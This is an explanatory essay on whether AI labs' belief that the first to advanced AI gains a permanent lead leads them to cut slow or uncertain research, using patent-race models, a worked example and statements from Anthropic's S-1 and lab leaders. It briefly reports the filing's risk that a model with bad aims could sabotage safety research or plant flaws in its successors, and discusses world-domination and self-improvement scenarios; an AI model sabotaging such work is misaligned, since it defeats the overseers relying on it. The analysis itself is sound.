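# How beliefs about decisive advantage affect AI labs' funding of exploratory research

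## Background: decisive advantage and exploratory research

AI labs are the organizations that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each has to divide a limited stock of compute (the chips, data centers and electricity used to train, test and run models) among many possible uses. Some uses have fairly predictable results. A lab that trains a larger version of its current language model, a program that learns from text to produce new text, can forecast roughly how much better the new version will be. Other uses may take years to produce results, or fail. Some AI developers also expect that whichever lab first reaches a certain level of AI will gain a lead that its rivals cannot close. The question is whether this expectation leads labs to spend less on slow or uncertain research. For example, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*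 (2026) predicts that a race in which everyone places enormous value on being first would draw time and resources away from safety research.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, helps decide which ideas get compute. The Core Memory podcast episode *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) describes him ranking 300 internal projects at a lab of about 500 people. The projects compete directly because compute can move between them. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan reports that Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that serves research, model development, customers and internal needs. Gan models a hypothetical lab that puts 50 percent of its compute into making models more capable, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers.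 Any lab that wants to increase the share for safety research has to take compute from another use.

Most of Gan's 50 percent could go to the established line, the approach a lab already knows to work. At present, this mainly means scaling and refining large language models. Some could go to a new paradigm, an approach to building AI that would replace or substantially change the established line. A lab's research portfolio is how it divides its staff, money and compute among all these lines.

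### Three versions of decisive advantage

A decisive advantage is a lead in business or power so large that rivals can no longer catch up. People who expect one can mean quite different things by it.

The mildest form of decisive advantage is a lasting commercial lead. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that the first lab to reach advanced capabilities may capture the entire market, thanks to its data, its hold on scarce talent and network effects (a product becomes more useful as more people use it). Being first brings some commercial benefit in almost any industry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator can enjoy a period of effective monopoly even if anyone may legally use it. That monopoly is temporary, and a head start becomes a decisive advantage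 only if something keeps it from shrinking.

In another version, the lead compounds. If the best model speeds up research on its successor, the lab that has it pulls further ahead of its rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised the possibility that this could happen between countries in an essay excerpted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*: "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, thought a lead of "mere months" might be enough, because in a rapid burst of self-improvement a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes a commercial form of the idea in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He reads the company's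 core plan as "closing the loop", with AI improving AI, and reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this.

Compounding is not guaranteed, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last and rivals may copy the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, write that a competitor can train its own model on the leading model's outputs or steal the leading model. They put AI companies' cybersecurity at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 means being able to keep out a determined and well-resourced state.

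The most extreme version comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". A project with this advantage could form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top. A singleton need not be a tyranny, since many people's wishes could shape what the agency does. Participants in an online reading group on the book (KatjaGrace, 2014, *Superintelligence 7*) looked for historical cases of decisive advantage. One proposed the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and army and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

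In the same discussion, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a more general doubt, based mostly on arithmetic. If a project with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times more productive, it would still produce only a modest fraction of the world's output. At 1,000 times, it would remain smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano agreed that a very fast jump in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such a jump. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* paraphrases a similar objection, that growth will probably be continuous and spread over many projects, with others always close behind the frontrunner and ready to form coalitions against it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the size of the gap matters. An AI at capability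 level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29.

These versions give a lab very different reasons to hurry. A lab that comes second in a market can still have a large business, but coming second to a project that dominates the world might be worth nothing.

### The race and its prize

Economists study contests of this kind with a model called the patent race. Several firms work toward one invention, each decides how much to spend, and the first to finish gets the patent. The model's central feature is that a firm's return depends on both whether it succeeds and whether it does so before the others. In *Patent races*, Paul Belleflamme (2014) traces the model to papers by Loury in 1979 and by Lee and Wilde in 1980. He also says the literature is mainly theoretical, partly because real patent races are hard to identify. The model is more useful for working out what follows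 from an assumption about the prize than for describing how firms behave.

Two newspapers chasing the same story are in a race like this. Suppose the prize for breaking the story is $100,000 in extra sales. If the other paper earns $30,000 by printing it a day later, the runner-up share, written *s*, is 0.3, and being first instead of second is worth $70,000. When *s* is 0, the contest is winner-take-all, meaning that only the first to finish earns anything, and being first is worth the full $100,000. So a fall in *s* makes being first more valuable, even though the prize is unchanged.

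The arrival rate is the chance per day that a newspaper gets the story, given that it has not done so yet. At a constant rate of 10 percent a day, the average wait is ten days, and nine days without success do not make success on the tenth more likely. Adding a second reporter raises the rate. Gan uses the same quantity for disasters and calls it a hazard, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophe that has not happened yet. If one of two newspapers has already confirmed half the story, it is the leader and the other is the laggard.

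In these terms, a belief in decisive advantage is largely a belief that *s* is low. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between countries and uses a nearly opposite measure, "Winner's Advantage", which runs from 0 for no advantage to 1 for winner-takes-all. But a leader can have a decisive advantage even when *s* is well above 0, for example if the other lab falls permanently behind but keeps a third of the market. Beliefs about *s* are also distinct from beliefs about the size of the prize. A lab could come to expect far more money from advanced AI, for both the winner and the runner-up, without changing its estimate of *s*.

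It is also debatable whether AI development is a race. A race needs a finish, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that "there is no GDP race" between countries, because no level of national income ends the contest. In their view, a decisive strategic advantage serves as the finish line in AI development. A compounding lead could also create one, at the point where rivals can no longer catch up. Ordinary competition for customers has no obvious end, so the patent-race model fits it less well.

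### Slow, uncertain, and no help in winning

Exploratory research is research whose success is uncertain, whose payoff is distant, or both. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, James March (1991) distinguished exploitation, which covers refinement, efficiency and execution, from exploration, which covers search, experimentation and discovery. An organization needs both, though they compete for the same scarce resources. One that only explores runs many experiments and gets little from them, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a second-rate method. March thought organizations tend to drift toward exploitation because the returns from exploration are "systematically less certain, more remote in time". Practice strengthens the drift, because a firm can get so good at an inferior method that a better but unfamiliar one never looks worth trying. These pressures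 don't depend on competition, so labs would probably favor their established line of research even without a race, and any effect of a race would come on top of that.

March's "exploration" is too broad here because it includes both slow work and uncertain work, which a race may affect differently. In newspaper reporting, for example, a request for public records that will certainly produce the documents in three months is slow, while getting information from a source who might talk tomorrow or never is uncertain. Fact-checking is neither slow nor uncertain. It may take only an afternoon, but it makes the story accurate without getting it any sooner. An editor who expects a rival to publish within the week has no use for the records request, may well gamble on the source, and will be tempted to skip the fact-check.

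New paradigms are usually slow and uncertain, but one that works might win the race. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, are a recent example of a research bet that succeeded. Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026) follows the work from an internal project called Q* to the model o1 and credits it with opening a new era for the field. Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026) lists reasoning among the company's biggest bets. Reasoning has since become part of the established line of research, so whether work counts as exploratory depends on the date. Because everyone now knows this bet succeeded, it is a poor guide to how such bets look beforehand.

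Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained model and why it gives the outputs it does. Some of this work, such as trying to understand a large model completely, is slow and uncertain, but applying a known tool to a new model can be quick and fairly predictable. Interpretability is at a disadvantage in a race because it mostly makes the resulting AI safer or better understood and does little to bring it sooner. In Gan's division, it would fall mainly under the 5 percent for safety, while a new paradigm would draw on the 50 percent for capability.

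Gan notes that legitimate safety research can advance capability and that the two are hard to tell apart. For example, a tool that shows why a model fails may help engineers fix it. When Anthropic (2026) announced $65 billion of new funding in May, it listed safety and interpretability research among the expected uses, alongside more compute and larger products. Anthropic did not give an amount for each use, so the announcement is not evidence of the size of its research budget.

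Safety work can set a lab back in two separate ways, by delaying its AI or by reducing the AI's performance. Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the AI is ready, and also a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In a close race, either setback could lose a lab its lead. A frontrunner with a comfortable margin could accept some of both.

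### From belief to budget

A belief in decisive advantage reduces exploratory research only if four things happen in turn. First, the people who set budgets must believe that most of the prize goes to whoever is first. Second, that belief must change the relative value the lab places on different lines of research. If every line became twice as valuable, the lab might spend more in total, but it would have no reason to divide the money differently. Third, the new values must affect how the lab allocates compute and staff, through decisions such as Chen's ranking. Fourth, the new allocation must change the research that gets done.

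Research results may not fall in proportion to funding. In Gan's baseline, halving the share of compute that goes to capability research slows progress to about 71 percent of its former pace. If other research responds similarly, its results will fall by a smaller proportion than its budget. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of models is current for half as long, so safety researchers have half the time to learn from it. Safety research could therefore suffer even if its budget isn't cut.

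"Spending less" is ambiguous too, because a lab's total compute grows. In Gan's scenario it doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent for safety amounts to twice as much compute after six months. A lab could cut the share for exploratory research from 10 percent to 6 in that time and still give it more compute than before. The share reflects the lab's priorities, but how much research gets done depends more on the amount.

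A belief in decisive advantage can affect research funding in this way even if it is false. If Christiano is right to doubt that any lab is likely to pull decisively ahead, labs that expect otherwise could still give up useful research to pursue an advantage they are unlikely to gain. Conversely, a real decisive advantage cannot affect budgets in this way if nobody who sets them expects it.

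## What AI labs believe about being first

In early 2023, Anthropic was trying to raise $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. In investor documents that TechCrunch obtained and AIwire (2023) summarized, the company said its models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". It also predicted that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", meaning later rounds of training new models.

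Anthropic's prediction is worth checking because, unlike most statements of a belief in decisive advantage, it comes with a date. It is also weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic wrote of "companies", in the plural. Several labs could share the lead and keep overtaking one another while everyone else fell permanently behind. The prediction is therefore compatible with a fairly high runner-up share within that group, where a lab could come second and still do very well.

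### How the forecast has turned out

Anthropic's own rise fits poorly with its forecast that AI labs' positions would become fixed. In 2023, the company was looking for a few hundred million dollars. By December 2025, just before it expected positions to become fixed, investors valued it at $183 billion and many people saw it as the favorite in enterprise AI, the business of selling AI to other companies (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI and Google were both much better known.

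It did not stay comfortably ahead either. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than in the quarter before, and Mowshowitz still counts this as a struggle relative to OpenAI and others. He puts it down partly to users' dislike of several Claude Opus models and partly to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which impressed people. (Anthropic's forecasts about itself have not been reliable either. In 2025 it told investors that its annual rate of revenue could reach $70 billion by 2028. The 2026 quarter already works out at $67 billion a year.)

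Kedrosky (2026), who writes about investment and risk, reports in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* that more than 80 percent of that quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. He thinks the company is in a "rapid race against churn" and has to keep replacing its product. He expects the premium that labs can charge for their newest models to shrink as the models converge.

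The same figure also suggests that a temporary lead could be valuable. If customers move to the newest model within months, the lab with the best model could briefly take most of the market. Labs could then face something close to a winner-take-all contest every six months without any of them gaining a decisive advantage, because each contest would start from nearly level positions. A lab would then care a great deal about being first, even though it would have no reason to think it would stay first.

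The gap is also short outside the leading labs. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses benchmark scores to estimate the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

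This comparison leaves out unreleased models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI had an unreleased model more powerful than Astra, which solved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. The gap between the best model inside a leading lab and the best one a rival can download may therefore be well over three months, and outsiders cannot measure it.

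The 2023 forecast is about the cycles after 2026, most of which have not happened yet. But if a closed group were forming, the labs outside it should be falling further behind by now, and a three-month lag suggests that they are not. So far the forecast looks wrong, at least for the models the public can see.

### The plan in the S-1

Before an American company first sells shares to the public, it must file a Form S-1 describing its business and risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing.

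Mowshowitz's reading of the plan, that Anthropic must get AI to improve AI or lose to its rivals, could mean two things. It might mean only that a lab without self-improving AI cannot compete with labs that have it. Three labs might then develop it within a few months of one another and all do good business, and *s* could be high. Or it might mean that the first lab to develop it gains a permanent lead, in which case *s* is close to 0. Only the second meaning is a belief in decisive advantage, though either would give Anthropic a reason to put compute into automating its research.

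In its IPO filing, Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). It adds that capabilities may then "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. These statements don't establish how long the best model would stay the best.

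Anthropic has already carried out part of the plan. Nolan quotes it as saying that its models "write a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our ...", which includes safety research. Anthropic presents this as a risk, since a model with bad aims could sabotage the work or plant flaws in its successors. It also warns that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries. This is close to Bostrom's political version of decisive advantage, but Anthropic describes it as a harm to society and does not predict who would hold the power.

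According to the filing, a single share held through the seven co-founders' company will carry 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, while a trust of people with no financial stake in Anthropic elects a majority of the board. Public shareholders will therefore have little power to make the company hurry or slow down. If a belief in decisive advantage affects Anthropic's research budget, it will mostly be because its founders, managers and trustees hold that belief.

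### Calls to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI able to design and train its own successors "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Fortune (2026) reported that the company said it favored a pause, but only if several of the leading labs, in more than one country, stopped on the same terms. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the aim as preparing for a coordinated slowdown that would include Anthropic.

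Amodei called for a slowdown again in September. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call. Amodei's later essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes measures including a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can be used to help build the next one. Anthropic does not intend to adopt such a wait alone. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what its rivals do, but considers the other measures useless unless the whole industry takes part.

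Suppose two evenly matched labs are competing for a prize worth 100 to whichever is first, and *s* is the fraction of that prize that the second lab gets. If one lab slows down alone and its chance of being first falls from 50 percent to 20, its expected winnings fall from 50 to 20 when *s* is 0, but only from 95 to 92 when *s* is 0.9. If both labs slow down equally, the odds stay even and they lose only time. So a lab that refuses to slow down alone, but would do so with others, probably thinks that *s* is well below 1. Its refusal doesn't show how far below, because it would behave the same way at 0.5 as at 0.

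A lab might also refuse to wait, regardless of its share of the prize, because its restraint would do little to reduce the danger if that danger comes from whichever lab is fastest. Amodei's proposed wait is also about as long as the lag Raschka measured, so even open-weight models might catch up with those of a lab that waited alone.

A lab that was sure of gaining a decisive advantage, and worried about nothing else, would have little reason to agree to a joint slowdown, so support for one is some evidence against that certainty. But Amodei also worries about catastrophe, and according to Nolan he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. The winner would get nothing in that outcome either, and models of racing and catastrophe include this possibility.

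OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has gone further than most lab leaders in criticizing an all-out race. In remarks quoted by Axios, he wrote that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. He also thought that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Both views are about danger, and he could hold them however long he expected the leading lab to stay ahead.

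On the *Access* podcast in September 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly. If superintelligence came in three years and Meta had planned for five, he said, the company would be out of position. He believes the prize is very large and that being late carries a penalty, but a company that is out of position may still be able to recover.

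The plainest winner-take-all statement comes from a government official, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent. He rejected a pause, arguing that China would not join one, and said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". For Bessent, *s* is close to 0 between countries. His statement is weak evidence about a race between OpenAI and Anthropic, because the United States would still be ahead if either won.

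### Would self-improvement make a lead permanent?

The evidence that rivals catch up comes mostly from years when people did the research. Someone who expects AI to take over that research can accept this evidence and still think that rivals will soon stop catching up. Leads could then compound, because the lab with the best model would get the most help with its research. The lab would not have to sell that model, and if it kept the model in-house, competitors could not catch up by training on its outputs. It could develop several generations of models before anyone outside had used the first.

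A lab that starts behind does not necessarily fall further behind in time. Suppose that two labs have equal compute, neither copies the other, and each one's rate of progress depends only on how good its own best model is. If the follower starts three months behind, it will take the same steps at the same pace as the leader did once it reaches the leader's starting level, so it will stay three months behind.

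A three-month lead matters more when capability grows faster. A lab three months behind has 84 percent of the leader's capability if capability, on some scale, doubles every year, but only 12.5 percent if it doubles every month.

Whether doubling becomes that fast depends on how strongly better AI speeds up research. In a simple model, capability *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A* raised to a power *p*. If *p* is below 1, growing difficulty offsets some of the help from better models, and the ratio between the two labs' capabilities drifts back toward 1. If *p* is 1, the ratio stays constant. If *p* is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last, and the leader pulls away without limit. In this model, expecting self-improvement to produce a decisive advantage mostly means expecting *p* to stay above 1 until a three-month lead is too large to make up.

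Money could strengthen the effect, because the labs may not have equal compute. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) describes the two companies' race to go public as a contest for chips, data centers and talent, in which the first to list gains an immediate advantage. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, and Ingram's *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (2026) calls the share offering the largest in history. If a lead in models brings in money, and money buys compute, the follower's lag could become longer as well as more harmful.

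The best argument against the idea that one lab or country can gain a decisive advantage is that ideas spread. *Winners Can't Take All in AI* (Sun, 2025) contrasts AI with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in secret. AI grew over decades out of an international network of scientists, so in Sun's view the United States could not win outright even if it tried. Sun cites a study of 350,000 AI scientists and five million papers, in which American and Chinese researchers had more impact when they wrote together. This doesn't establish that collaboration increased their impact, since stronger researchers may find it easier to get partners abroad. A network of people who publish also matters less if a lab's own models do the research and the lab keeps the results to itself.

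People also carry ideas from lab to lab. For example, former senior staff of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and within five years Anthropic was competing with OpenAI for first place. OpenAI's early lead therefore gave OpenAI little protection from people who knew how it worked. Automation might reduce this spread of ideas too, if fewer people understand how the best model was developed.

Compute is a firmer obstacle. Even clever automated researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and if thousands of them are waiting for the same data centers, progress will speed up far less than in proportion to their number. Scarce compute thus keeps *p* down. Mills reports that Anthropic admits it has underestimated its compute needs before. Kedrosky adds that it leases huge amounts of compute, mostly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell competing services. At present, a lab about to gain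 a permanent lead would still depend partly on its rivals' machines.

There is also little sign yet of runaway growth. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). The next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements could be true if AI's help roughly offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Progress would then stay steady, and *p* would be no higher than 1.

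The reply is stronger than the argument on present evidence. But that evidence comes from labs where people still direct most of the research, and *p* could rise once they no longer do. OpenAI says it has already reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and the argument is about what comes after that. Another year of close competition between labs would therefore count against the argument only if AI were doing much more of the research by then.

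### Belief and salesmanship

Anthropic had an obvious reason to tell investors in 2023 that a lead would last. The claim made its shares look more valuable and made waiting for the next funding round look like a mistake. Startups often oversell themselves, so its pitch deck alone is poor evidence of what the founders thought.

A company's incentives in the risk section of an S-1 are the opposite of those in a pitch deck. Investors can sue over a serious danger that the S-1 left out, so the company's lawyers prefer to list every way it might fall behind. Anthropic describes leaders whom nobody can catch in its deck and, by Mowshowitz's account, describes losing to rivals that automate research first in its S-1. The two views are similar despite the different incentives, which suggests that the belief is at least partly sincere. This is only modest evidence, because investors who accept either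 message have a reason to pay for more compute.

Some employees have said similar things against their own interests. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic over what he saw as a race with OpenAI: "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed with him about the danger but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Neither was making a sales pitch. Coxon's remark is evidence that the labs are racing, but they could be racing for a temporary lead.

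Labs' statements to governments need the same care. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote on X that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A lab that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down together should welcome rules that bind its rivals equally. It might still object that state rules would not bind a Chinese competitor, so its lobbying on a rule covering all the leading labs would be better evidence of its sincerity.

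Spending is harder to fake than public statements, but it fits more than one belief. By Mills's figure, Anthropic has made about $750 billion of computing commitments, while its customers can cut their use fairly quickly. A lab wouldn't take on that much risk just to make its public statements look sincere, but it would if it expected an enormous market with room for several winners. The commitments show that Anthropic expects a large payoff, but not how much of it Anthropic thinks a runner-up would get.

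Better evidence would come from choices that make sense only if a lead lasts. For example, a lab might keep a finished model off the market because the model's help with research is worth more than the sales. OpenAI may have done this with its unreleased model, or the model may not have been ready. Internal forecasts would also be evidence, since a company that expects a winner-take-all contest should plan both for winning and for the collapse of its business. The $70 billion that Anthropic mentioned for 2028 is the kind of figure an ordinary growing company gives its investors. The most revealing evidence would be documents not meant for investors or officials, such as a memo rejecting a research project because its results would arrive after the race was over.

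## Why a race counts against slow research

Companies routinely value future money less than present money, usually by applying a discount rate. At 10 percent a year, a payment due in one year is worth about 90 percent of the same payment today. A lab that rejected a project because its results would arrive after the race was over would be reasoning the same way. In a race, the lab also has to allow for the chance that someone else will have taken the payment by then.

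### A rival as a discount rate

Suppose a rival lab has an arrival rate of 1 a year, so it takes a year on average to finish. The chance that it hasn't finished after one year is 37 percent. If the contest is winner-take-all and your own lab is certain to finish in one year, you have a 37 percent chance of a prize that a year's wait has reduced to 90 percent of its value, so your prospects are worth about 33 percent of the prize. If you need two years, they are worth 11 percent. You would get the same figures with no rival and a discount rate of 110 percent a year.

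A lab in a winner-take-all race should generally discount everything it might win at *r* + *d*, where *r* is its rivals' combined arrival rate and *d* is the discount rate. *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) built this into the original patent-race model. Each firm pays upfront for an arrival rate *a*, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Before costs, a firm's position is worth *a*/(*a* + *r* + *d*) of the prize. Because *r* and *d* appear only as a sum, a patient lab with fast rivals should value a future win just as an impatient lab with no rivals would.

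Loury found that each firm spends less when it has more rivals, although the invention still arrives sooner because more firms are trying. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, reversed the result about spending by assuming that firms pay most of their costs as they go, instead of at the start, and stop paying once somebody wins. A fast rival still makes a firm less likely to win, but it also lets the firm stop paying sooner, and each firm now spends more when it has more rivals. AI labs pay in both ways, since they sign long commitments for compute, which resemble Loury's payment at the start, and pay salaries month by month. The theory therefore gives no clear prediction about whether a race raises a lab's total spending on research.

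It also leaves out how a race might change the way a lab divides that spending, because firms in both models have only one line of research.

### A choice between two lines

Consider a lab competing for a prize of 1. Its established line succeeds at a rate of *a* = 0.2 per year, so it would take five years on average. The lab also has an exploratory idea that would take a year to test (*T* = 1) and has a 40 percent chance of working (*p* = 0.4). If the idea works, it succeeds at a rate of *b* = 2 per year, so it would take another six months on average. If it fails, the lab goes back to the established line, having lost a year. The discount rate is 0.1 per year.

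With no rival, the established line is worth 0.2/0.3, or 0.667. After a test year, the lab would have a 40 percent chance of a line worth 0.952 and a 60 percent chance of returning to the established line, worth 0.667. The average is 0.781, or 0.707 after discounting by a year. That is more than 0.667, so the lab should explore.

If the lab also faces rivals with a combined arrival rate of 1 in a winner-take-all contest, the value of the established line falls to 0.2/1.3, or 0.154. Finishing the test before any rival wins would put the lab in a much better position, worth 0.350 on average. But the chance that no rival wins during the year is only 37 percent. After accounting for that risk and the ordinary discount, exploring is worth 0.117, so the lab should stay with the established line.

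Written out, with *G*(*r*) for the value of a line in a winner-take-all race against rivals with rate *r*:

- established line: *G*(*r*) = *a*/(*a* + *r* + *d*)
- exploratory line: *G*(*r*) = e^(−(*d* + *r*)*T*) · [*p*·*b*/(*b* + *r* + *d*) + (1 − *p*)·*a*/(*a* + *r* + *d*)]

In most contests, the runner-up still gets something. A lab that finishes gets the runner-up share *s* whatever its rivals have done, and it gets the remaining 1 − *s* only if it is first. Its line of research is therefore worth *s*·*G*(0) + (1 − *s*)·*G*(*r*), and rivals affect only the second term.

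| Runner-up share | Established line | Exploring, one-year test | Exploring, three-month test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (same as no rival) | 0.667 | 0.707 | 0.762 |
| 0.8 | 0.564 | 0.589 | 0.663 |
| 0.2 | 0.256 | 0.235 | 0.365 |
| 0 (winner-take-all) | 0.154 | 0.117 | 0.266 |

With a one-year test, exploring is the better choice if *s*, the share of the prize that the runner-up keeps, is above about 0.48. Labs don't know *s*, so they have to use its expected value. Suppose a lab expects the runner-up to keep 80 percent of the prize if the winner's lead is not decisive, and nothing if it is. If the lab thinks a decisive lead has a 25 percent chance, its expected *s* is 0.6, and it should explore. It should stop exploring once it puts that chance above about 40 percent. So a lab could give up exploratory research because of the risk of a decisive lead, even if it considers such a lead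 less likely than not.

### Delay and uncertainty

The last column of the table changes only the length of the test. The idea still has a 60 percent chance of failure, yet exploring is now the better choice at every value of *s*. The race made exploring less attractive because of the year of waiting, not the risk of failure. The lab should accept a test of up to 19 months if it has no rival, but only up to nine months in the winner-take-all race.

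Uncertainty still matters when the test is slow, because a lab that waits a year needs a good reason to. For the one-year test to be worthwhile, the chance of success has to be at least 25 percent with no rival and 63 percent in the winner-take-all race. For the three-month test, the figures are only 6 and 10 percent. An outsider who saw a lab turn down year-long projects with 40 percent odds might think it had become afraid of risk, when it was really short of time. (If two lines take equally long, a race can even favor the riskier one.)

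Setting *p* to 0 represents research that does nothing to help a lab win, such as a safety study that holds up all other work for the test year. With no rival, that year lowers the lab's prospects from 0.667 to 0.603, or by about a tenth. In the winner-take-all race, it lowers them from 0.154 to 0.051, or by two-thirds. A lab that cared only about the prize would skip the study either way, but one that also cared about safety would give up a far larger share of its prospects by running the study in a race. Much safety research runs alongside other work and takes compute instead of holding everything up, so it would lower the lab's prospects by less.

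### What the example leaves out

The example assumes a lot of competition. A combined rate of 1 is equivalent to five rivals, each as fast as the lab's own established line. In a winner-take-all race against one such rival, exploring is still better, by 0.435 to 0.400. It is also better against two, and the established line becomes better only with three. The margins are small even with five rivals, when a lab that explored anyway would give up only about 0.04 of the prize. Moderately different assumptions, or a research chief who favored exploring, could therefore change the decision.

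The rivals also don't react to what the lab does. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, study two firms that do react. Each can develop a product with an old technology or do research to find a faster one, and only the first to finish the product gets paid. Suppose, as in the example, that developing the product takes five years on average with the old technology and six months with the new one, once a firm has found it. Two firms that wanted the highest joint profit would both look for the new technology if finding it took less than four and a half years on average.

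Under Kim and Poggi's formula, what competing firms do depends on how long that search takes:

- Below about two years and three months, both keep searching even after the other has succeeded.
- Between that and about four years and one month, both search at first, but once one firm finds the new technology, the other goes back to the old one and hopes to finish first.
- Above about four years and one month, neither searches at all.

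When two equal firms race, they begin nearly all the slow research that would have been worth doing if they had worked together. The main damage comes later, when the firm that is behind abandons that research. This happens only if each firm can see the other's progress. If progress is secret, as it often is at AI labs, a firm cannot use its rival's progress to decide when to quit. It either keeps searching or, after a while, moves part of its effort back to the old technology.

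The worked example assumes that the lab has to put all its effort into one line of research. A real lab could test a new idea while continuing work on the old one, and in Gan's model, reducing the compute for a line of research slows it less than proportionally. The example therefore probably exaggerates how much progress a lab loses by exploring.

The example also keeps arrival rates constant, so past work never helps. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, calls races like this "memory-less" and reviews others in which experience builds up. In some of those, a leader that is far enough ahead is certain to win and can ignore its rivals. Its effective *r* is then 0, so it can return to slow research. The prospect of a decisive lead could therefore discourage exploration while the race is close, but a lab that gained such a lead could have more reason to explore. Gilbert adds that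 a leader is less likely to be this safe when discovery is uncertain, since a firm that is behind may get lucky.

There may also be no single prize. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that earn profits continuously, and each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A firm that arrives a year late loses some profit but isn't shut out. The worked example better fits a lab that expects the race to end, for instance because it thinks the first lab to automate its research will pull away from everyone else.

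Finally, the lab faces the same rivals whichever line of research it picks. In many fields, researchers who choose an unpopular topic face less competition. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) give the example of Didier Queloz, who began a doctorate in 1992 and looked for planets around other stars. Astronomers had searched for a decade without finding any, which lowered the odds of success but had also driven away competitors. Queloz found one and shared the 2019 Nobel Prize in Physics. Choosing an unpopular paradigm protects an AI lab less, because its rivals are racing to build advanced AI by any method. Even if nobody else is working on the lab's idea, a rival could win with a larger language model.

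### When to stop improving an idea

A race can also shorten research that is already under way. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models researchers who privately make a breakthrough and must decide how long to develop it before publishing. More time improves the work but gives a rival longer to publish first.

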